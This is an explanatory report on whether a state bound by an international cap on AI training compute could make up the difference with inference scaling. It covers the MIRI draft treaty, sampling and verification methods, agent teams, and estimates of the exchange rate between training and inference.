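# National inference capacity as a substitute for forbidden frontier pretraining

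## What would a cap on training forbid, and what would it leave a state free to do?

A training cap forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers have proposed that governments use such caps to halt the development of more powerful AI, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. A training cap does not by itself limit how much computation a country may use to run the models it already has. Since 2024 developers have learned to get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. A state with enough chips might therefore use its existing models heavily to try to gain some of the capability that the cap prevents it from getting through training.

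### Training a model and running it

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model from 2025, illustrates the line between the two activities. It has 117 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. About 5.1 billion of them are active at any one step, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word.

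Development begins with pretraining. The model tries to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training then adapts the model for particular uses. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software makes the behavior that succeeded more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes post-training as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

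Engineers measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with decimal points. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a five followed by 24 zeros).

A model's parameters stay fixed after training. Running the finished model is called inference, and each run takes computation. Each active parameter needs roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so gpt-oss-120b uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, and training the model took as much computation as some 50 billion such answers. Inference is therefore attractive to a state that is forbidden to train, because it could use a thousand times the usual computation on a single hard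 question and still use only one part in 50 million of what training took.

The model is also open-weight, meaning OpenAI published its parameters. Anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and governments cannot recall the copies through a later treaty.

### The clearest proposal

Scher and colleagues work on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their paper contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

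The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must declare the code, data and expected computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list and approve it in writing. Runs below 10²² need no permission. The draft caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, and this cap also covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

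These rules would forbid training gpt-oss-120b again, because its training run was five times the cap, but anyone could keep running it. An owner could also post-train it with up to 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of the compute used in its original training, though inspectors would monitor runs of 10²² FLOP or more. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. They judged it no longer feasible to stop people from using those with public weights, but still feasible to stop large modifications.

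The same division applies to large clusters. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips, sixteen of which cost around $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Private companies could keep their data centres and chips and use them for permitted work. The notes to the draft give the example of running old models, including the existing versions of ChatGPT.

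The drafters chose the figure of sixteen by calculating how much training that many chips could do. At an efficiency they call realistic but optimistic, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. At the same efficiency, a serving cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. A state that kept such a cluster for inference could therefore break the cap, so the agreement depends on inspectors being able to tell whether the chips are used for training or inference. One method is to allow only slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections can serve a model but can't train one.

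None of the fifteen articles sets a ceiling on the FLOP a country may spend on inference, on the length of an answer or on the number of copies that may work on a problem together. Several provisions could still get in the way:

- The technical body may restrict the speed of chips or of the links between them to make verification possible, and chips must be switched off where it cannot verify their use.
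- Chip production may continue under tracking, but the United States and China, sitting as the Executive Council, may limit the world's annual output to prevent stockpiling.
- The draft restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and the notes count better algorithms for inference as part of that progress.

The last of these creates an odd boundary between using inference methods and researching them. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models (the most capable models of the time) excludes techniques that don't change the parameters, such as prompting. A state could apply known inference methods on any scale its chips allowed, but its researchers might break the agreement by looking for better ones. The technical body would also watch for new prompting methods that made an old model much stronger, and could propose lower thresholds in response.

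Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference largely unrestricted. Continued use of AI gives countries a reason to join, and the researchers think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. They also judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means, if a model could cause a catastrophe when run or could automate much of AI development. They list the rise of inference scaling among the early signs that their plan might rely too heavily on how developers have built AI so far.

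*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) instead proposes an international agency to oversee both the training and the running of AI, with limits on computation that are legally binding in member countries. Those limits would also apply to a state that substituted inference for training.

### Thresholds in existing law

No international training cap is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The closest proposal under discussion at the end of 2026 is a voluntary scheme among companies. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would not bind governments. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science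 officer, responded in December with an offer to collaborate and a list of objections.

Some laws contain FLOP thresholds that trigger extra duties, but a developer who meets those duties may train a model of any size. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the main ones. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible source of systemic risk and places extra requirements on its developer once the model is on the EU market. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a revenue test, to decide which companies must make certain public disclosures. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would prohibit training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

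### How far the frontier lies above the cap

The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a newer, higher estimate from the New York Times of nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10²⁷, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The reported hardware is consistent with a very large run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The table compares these runs with some smaller ones, using estimates from Scher and colleagues for the first two models and from Epoch AI for the next two.

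| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | just under 10²⁷ | nearly 1,000 |

However, the largest run is a poor guide to how much compute frontier performance requires. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less (reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, this figure includes post-training. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, the gap in training compute between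 a capped model and some frontier models is probably less than a factor of a hundred, rather than the thousand that the record run suggests. Outside estimates of training compute also look less reliable than they did, which matters for any rule written in FLOP.

The gap a state would have to close with inference also depends on the model it starts with. The cap applies only to new training runs, so a country whose companies had already trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP could keep running it. That country would fall behind only if someone outside the agreement, or in breach of it, trained something larger. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A rival that kept up that pace for three years would be about 125 times ahead in training compute. A country whose best model was gpt-oss-120b would start with a nearly 200-fold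 gap to GPT-6 Astra, and the gap would be nearly 1,000-fold for a country that had to train a new model under the cap.

### Ord's challenge

Ord illustrates the difficulty for training thresholds with a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which might perform at the level of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute. If that is right, a state could fully comply with the MIRI cap and still get results like those of the largest training run on record.

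The example uses 10,000 times more inference compute to make up for a 1,000-fold cut in training compute, or about 22 times more inference for each tenfold cut in training. For gpt-oss-120b, a 10,000-fold increase would raise the compute for the answer from 10¹⁴ FLOP to 10¹⁸, the equivalent of 100 million tokens. The compute used to train the model would be enough for five million answers of that size, so a government could easily produce a few.

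Ord presents the numbers as a possibility and notes that current methods often reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help. Getting past it takes research and engineering. Developers had already moved some plateaus far. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Models with large training runs can also use extra inference, and Ord expects the most capable systems to keep relying on large amounts of compute. In a reply to Ord, Ruiloba Portilla measures a rate of exchange close to the one in the example but doubts that it holds over such a wide range.

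### Three meanings of "substitute"

Whether inference can substitute for training also depends on how much work the state wants done. If its chips can produce a billion ordinary answers a day, they can produce ten million that each use 100 times the computation. That falls to 100,000 answers at Ord's factor of 10,000, and to 10,000 at a factor of 100,000.

**Matching the frontier on a few chosen problems.** Ten thousand answers a day is plenty for a government that wants one mathematical proof, or the flaw in one piece of software. It can ignore the cost per answer and tolerate many failures, as long as it has a verifier, which is a way to check proposed answers, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Ord expects this use to come first, with factors as high as 100,000 on a small number of important tasks. This use also worries Ord most when it comes to misuse, since someone seeking the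 information needed to acquire a chemical or biological weapon doesn't need to run a model at scale.

**Matching a frontier model on a whole class of tasks.** The state wants its model to do as well as a frontier model across a class such as software maintenance, including on tasks that weren't chosen because they suit extra inference. Both the average result and the failures count. Ord thinks extra inference helps most on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, as in some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. A state could therefore succeed with one class of tasks and gain little from its spending on another.

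To match frontier-level results across its economy, a state would have to supply the extra inference for every task, with companies, hospitals and ministries all needing it at once. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that reached that level through pretraining. The shortfall can also appear as delay, with each task taking 100 times as long. To make up for it, the state would need 100 times as many chips or much more efficient ways of using the ones it had.

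## How does spending more computation on an answer make a fixed model better?

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, however hard the question is, so the user has to make it write more tokens to put more computation into an answer without altering the model. It can write one long sequence in which each step builds on the last, or many separate attempts from which someone then chooses. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling. Sequential scaling stops helping when the model no longer makes progress, and parallel scaling stops helping when nobody can tell which attempt is right.

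### Long reasoning chains

In the simplest method, the model writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can write down a partial result and use it a thousand tokens later, or try an approach, find a contradiction and start again. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one step is very hard for a language model, but working column by column turns the task into a series of easy steps.

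The computation needed for a chain grows faster than the chain's length. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate the computation for one token at about 2N + 2LdC, where N is the number of parameters, L is the number of layers (the successive stages of calculation in the network), d is the width of the attention mechanism that draws on earlier text, and C is the length of that text. The estimate of 10¹⁰ FLOP per token for gpt-oss-120b covers only the first term. The second term grows with each token, so its total over a chain is proportional to the square of the chain's length.

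Users can get short chains from many models by asking for step-by-step reasoning, but very long and productive chains mostly come from post-training. During reinforcement learning, a model learns to check results or drop bad approaches more often if doing so leads to more right answers. Developers can also train a model to imitate chains that another model has written, which takes little computation. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) turned pretrained Qwen3.5 models into reasoning models with 100 million tokens of such text. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per training token, that is about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the version with 9 billion parameters, far below the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires permission. Reinforcement learning on hard problems can take much more computation. What a state gains from longer reasoning depends on training that somebody has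 already done or that the cap still allows.

Longer chains of reasoning eventually stop helping for several reasons. An early mistake stays in the text and can cause errors in every later step. The chain can also outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, and models often use very long texts poorly even within that limit. Small models sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of tokens and never answer. A partial fix is budget forcing, in which the software cuts off the reasoning shortly before the limit so that the model has to write an answer. This raised the score of Sukthanker and Cameron's smallest model on two sets of mathematics problems from 44% to 54%, with no extra computation per token. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats budget forcing more generally as a way to control the length of reasoning. It can also prolong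 a chain by preventing the model from stopping.

### Repeated attempts

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different chain every time. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

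If each independent try has a probability p = 1% of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 99% after about 460. For small p, a 99% chance takes roughly 4.6/p tries, so a problem that the model solves a tenth as often needs ten times as many tries.

If a model lacks an idea that the problem requires, p is zero and every attempt fails, however many it makes. Most models give every possible text some tiny probability, so p is rarely exactly zero, but a p of one in a trillion is no more useful to a government than zero.

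In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how repeated attempts affect coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system then known solved 43% with a single attempt. On programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight models of the Pythia family, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the contest problems with 10,000 attempts at each.

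The formula greatly overestimates coverage when applied to the average success rate, so it should be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. If p were 27% for every problem, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the model's success rate on each problem and calculated 61%. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

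Differences in difficulty between problems also slow the later gains. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common statistical pattern, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts per problem and α is small when many problems are very hard. Halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. At α = 0.5, a state that had made 100 attempts per problem would need 400 for the first halving and 1,600 for the second.

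A small trial can't show how far this goes. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem are compatible with a range of success rates at larger numbers of attempts, even with unlimited problems. A hundred attempts can hardly distinguish a problem the model solves once in 100,000 tries from one it never solves. Forecasts for Ord's factor of 10,000 therefore rest on assumptions about the hardest problems unless someone has made attempts on that scale.

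Reinforcement learning can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt while lowering its chance of solving it within 256, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which compares both before and after training. The training can make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve while removing some rare approaches that worked on others. A state that planned to make thousands of attempts might therefore do better with a version of the model that performs worse on a single attempt.

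### Majority voting

A problem counts toward coverage if any sampled answer is right, but the user still has to find that answer. A user who can't check the answers usually takes the most common final answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10% each. A single attempt is usually wrong, but with enough attempts the right answer is almost certain to win a vote among them. If the model still gives the right answer 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win. Voting converges on the model's most common answer as the number of attempts grows, so it helps only on problems where that answer is right.

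Bay and Yearick measured both effects in 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and voting raised this to 45%. In more than half of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer won with fewer than half of the attempts because the wrong answers were scattered. The gains from voting had nearly stopped by 64 attempts, but coverage kept rising to 88%. For almost half of the problems, the model produced the right answer but voting did not select it.

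Brown and colleagues had found a similar gap with many more attempts. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best gain from voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting also needs answers that match exactly. It works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two good programs or policy papers will rarely be identical.

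### Best-of-N with a verifier

In best-of-N, a user makes N attempts, checks each one with a verifier and submits an answer that passes. If the verifier makes no mistakes, every gain in coverage becomes a gain in results. Proof checkers such as Lean come close because they check every logical step, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Most verifiers are less reliable, including test suites for software, reward models and language models acting as judges.

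Even a low error rate puts a ceiling on the result. Suppose that right answers always pass and that wrong ones pass with probability f. An attempt is right and passes with probability p, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = f = 1%, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. All 100 right answers pass, and so do about 99 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer picked at random is right about 50% of the time. A million attempts would produce a hundred times as many accepted answers, but still only about half of them would be right.

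Iyengar proves an exact version for any number of tries. The chance that an attempt passes is s = p + (1 − p)f, and the chance of submitting a right answer after k tries is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k. The table applies this formula to a problem with p = 1%.

| Tries | At least one right answer exists | Submitted answer is right, f = 0.1% | Submitted answer is right, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
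| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 43.5% |
| 460 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 91.0% | 50.3% |

The verifier's quality hardly matters for the first ten tries, but by a few hundred it is the main factor. The formula also shows that for more than half of accepted answers to be right, f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, must be smaller than about p, the model's chance of success on each try. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the verifier passes 1% of wrong answers, about 99% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Hard problems therefore require better verifiers as well as more attempts, and a state with a weaker model would most want to use its inference compute on these problems.

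Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated attempts on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed the original tests, then graded it with a much more thorough set. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that were wrong, and several could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers assumed that an accepted wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even if computation was free. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries go to the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

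This finding also changes how to interpret the jump from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite. The same tests selected the answer and graded it, so an incorrect program that passed them still counted as a success. The tests could also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, and that the tests for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, their set of programming contest problems, rejected solutions listed as correct. A year later, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) observed that most studies of best-of-N still assumed an accurate verifier.

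Work from 2026 mostly confirms the ceiling. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a hard set of problems from 60% to 69%, while the accuracy of a trained selector stayed at 38%. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived the effect in a simplified statistical model. Error keeps falling with more attempts when the judge is good, but when the judge is bad enough, error can rise beyond an optimal number of attempts. They saw a similar optimum when language models judged answers to school mathematics problems.

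Iyengar also finds that f depends on the model as well as the verifier. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o, whose errors are more plausible. This is consistent with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model makes far fewer errors in the first place. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, the formula with these values of f predicts that accepted answers will be right 97% of the time for the strong model and 88% for the weak one. A government that changed its model would have to measure f again.

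One remedy is to check each answer several times. If two verifiers each passed 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes were independent, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 50% to 99%. Real judges, however, tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to 500 MATH problems got past at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the results on those problems by at most 0.3 percentage points, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added 4.8 points at 64 attempts per question. Whether extra checking helps therefore has to be tested on each kind of problem.

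Many systems rank answers by score and submit the highest instead of accepting or rejecting each one. The outcome then depends on whether the top-scoring answers are right. In Iyengar's data, selecting answers by one combined score gave right answers for 86–93% of the MATH problems, compared with about 81% using the judges. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, worse than asking one judge once.

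### Tree search

Best-of-N checks only finished answers, so an attempt that goes wrong at the second step still runs to the end. In tree search, the model proposes several possible next steps, a scoring method rates them, and the software extends the most promising ones, returning to earlier branches if those fail.

Checking each step of a solution can take far less computation than repeating whole attempts. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one full attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so reaching a correct solution through whole attempts would take about 10,240 steps on average. With a perfect check after every step, the model would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total.

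Game-playing programs got much of their strength from computation spent choosing each move. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one trained network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and reached superhuman strength at Go while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue. This kind of search is harder in language, because the next step of an argument could be almost anything, whereas a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves.

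Good checks on unfinished work are also hard to find. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a verifier for finished answers need not give any guidance on intermediate steps. For example, a test suite that shows whether a finished program works can't show which of two half-written programs is closer to working. Errors in the step checks compound. If the check in the ten-step example passed 10% of wrong steps, each accepted step would be right 91% of the time and all ten would be right only 39% of the time, unless the search later found the mistake and went back.

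### Agents with long budgets and summarised memory

An agent is a model that can act as well as write. It works inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as running a program or searching a set of files. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then chooses its next action. This cycle can continue for hours or days.

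An agent can learn from the results of those actions, while a model that only reasons has to rely on what it already contains. For example, an agent can run its program, read the error message and correct the fault. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts separate and suggested this kind of feedback as an improvement, but warned that each attempt would take more computation.

A long job soon produces more text than fits in the context window. The harness then has the model summarize what it has done, what it has learned and what remains, and work continues from the summary with most of the earlier text removed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* describes a related method called Markovian Thinking, in which a model reasons in chunks of fixed size and learns what to carry from one to the next. Working in shorter texts also saves computation. Splitting a million tokens of reasoning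 into 100 separate chunks cuts the part of the computation that grows with the square of the length about a hundredfold, not counting the computation needed to read the summaries.

The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, and a mistake in the summary becomes a starting assumption for everything after it. A long job also needs some sign of progress, and if the tests are poor, an agent can spend a week improving something that was wrong on the first day. The loop also doesn't supply abilities that the model lacks. Iyengar examined 175 agent systems on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software problems, and found 26 problems that none of them had solved.

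A harness can run an agent many times, and each of the 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite was a complete agent session, so the limits of verifiers apply to whole sessions too. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the faults in one attempt. When a language model screened that attempt before submission, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the screen rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them.

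### Parallel teams of agents

Several agents can also work as a team, taking on different approaches or parts of a problem at the same time and sharing their results. When one agent finds that an approach fails, the others don't have to try it, and one agent can build on another's partial result, whereas repeated attempts made in isolation would each have to make every discovery alone.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is a striking case. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, running on an unreleased OpenAI model, found that the equations of fluid flow can produce a singularity, a point where speeds become infinite. The agents tried different approaches, shared interim findings and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to combine the promising ones, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*.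 The work took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

That comes to about 13 million tokens per agent. For gpt-oss-120b, writing 130 billion tokens would take around 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the simple estimate, less than 1/3,000 of its training compute. A state with a large cluster could easily generate that many tokens with that model. But the proof came from one of the strongest models in existence, and OpenAI's figures include no comparison with a weaker model or with agents that worked alone, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the model and how much from the agents working together. The problem also suited the method unusually well, because Lean could check the final proof.

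Extra agents add less when they share weaknesses. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, although different companies had trained the two models. Using both added 1.6 percentage points to coverage, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Copies of one model are likely to share even more weaknesses.

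The same problem affects agents that review each other's work. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under a standard formula, n votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones, and no number of judges with that correlation could be equivalent to more than 2.6. Teams also use tokens on coordination, and a false result that one agent reports can mislead the rest.

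### Test-time training and looped layers

Two other methods change the model itself. In test-time training, the software adjusts the model's parameters for each new task before the model answers, and restores them afterwards. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) studies this method on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The software rotates, mirrors or recolours the examples to make many variants, and trains the model on them. The model then answers every variant of the question, and the software reverses the changes in each answer and takes a vote.

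The researchers used two very small models, with 7 million and 18 million parameters. About twenty times more training per puzzle improved the score in every comparison, typically by 5 to 6 percentage points, but raised the computing time for 400 puzzles from 10–18 GPU-hours to 149–198. The method needs worked examples or other feedback for each task, which many real tasks lack. It would also count as training under the MIRI draft because it changes the parameters, though an adjustment that takes half an hour on one chip is far too small to need permission.

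Looping passes each token through some of the model's layers more than once, so the model does more computation per token without needing more parameters or storage. For example, running 6 of 24 layers twice increases the computation per token by 25%. In October 2026, Sukthanker and Cameron asked whether loops added after pretraining are worth the extra computation. They compared each looped model with an identically trained unlooped model, and then with the best unlooped use of the same inference compute, such as longer answers.

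The loop helped only the smallest model. With 0.8 billion parameters, the looped model raised the average score on two sets of mathematics problems from 44.2% to 48.3%, and it still led the best unlooped alternative by 2.5 points when both used budget forcing. At 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, the looped models did no better than their unlooped versions, even before counting the extra computation. The tests were hard enough to show a gain, since the 9-billion model scored up to 13 points above the 4-billion one on the harder ones.

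Loops do help when a model learns them during large-scale pretraining. Sukthanker and Cameron point to looped models pretrained on 7.7 trillion tokens that compete with ordinary models several times their size. A state could design loops into a new model trained under the cap, but their results give it little reason to add loops to a larger model it already has without more large-scale pretraining.

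## How much inference replaces a given amount of training?

The exchange rate is the factor by which inference must rise to keep performance equal after a tenfold cut in training compute. At a rate of 10, a state that uses a tenth of the training compute needs ten times as much inference on every task. Most published estimates imply rates between about 4 and 30, and one method reaches 100. All of them hold only over a limited range of training cuts, and the gap between a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest known training runs is near or beyond the end of that range.

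### The first estimates

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, written for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared five techniques. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut training compute about tenfold in exchange for somewhat more than a tenfold increase in inference compute, or the reverse. The table shows how large a trade they expected four of the techniques to allow, converted from figures reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. They gave no figures for the fifth, chain of thought, because users at the time could usually only turn it on or off.

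| Way to save training compute | Largest saving in training | Extra inference | Average rate per tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model on less data | 16× | 5× | 4 |
| Search more moves ahead (mainly in games) | 40× | 40× | 10 |
| Skip pruning, the removal of little-used parameters | about 10× | about 10× | about 10 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 28 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100 |

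Repeated attempts need the most inference for each unit of training they replace, but when answers are easy to check, they can replace far more training than any other method. Villalobos and Atkinson had in mind formal proofs and programs that must pass automatic tests. They expected few economically important tasks to be this easy to check, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. A state that already has a finished model can use search and repeated attempts, but the developer settles the model's size and pruning during training.

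Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a good combination of techniques might save two to three orders of magnitude of training compute, even when answers are not easy to check. They expected little further gain from combining more than two, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

On a chart with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, both in powers of ten, the combinations that reach the same score form a curve shaped like a rounded L. In the middle, the curve slopes, and a developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other. Towards the left it becomes almost vertical, because a model with too little training can't reach the score however long it runs. Towards the right it flattens, because even a very well-trained model needs some minimum of computation to answer. A training cap is a vertical line on this chart, with everything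 to its right forbidden, so a state can match a frontier score only if the sloping part of that score's curve extends to the left of the line. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the useful span at "often a few orders of magnitude".

Two other results are also about one order of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla cites a comparison in which a model without reasoning training would need about ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on three sets of science and mathematics questions. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports a similar gain from giving Llama 3.1 8B a searchable store of the kind of text used in pretraining, combined with voting among several answers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the unaided model would have needed at least 11 times more pretraining compute to do as well. Search and a second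 model that re-ranked the results accounted for a factor of 3.56. A state could easily copy this method, since a library of documents doesn't count as training.

### A measurement across published models

Ruiloba Portilla's study, written in August 2026 during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, is the most direct attempt to measure the rate for present-day models. It joins test results from the company Artificial Analysis to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers four benchmarks:

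- GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions
- AA Long Context Reasoning, which asks about long documents

Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP, then grouped the results within each band by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Extra tokens helped less and less until scores stopped rising.

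The same flattening appears in every half-year of releases. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they can use more tokens before their scores stop improving. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shows no steady trend. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not score highest.

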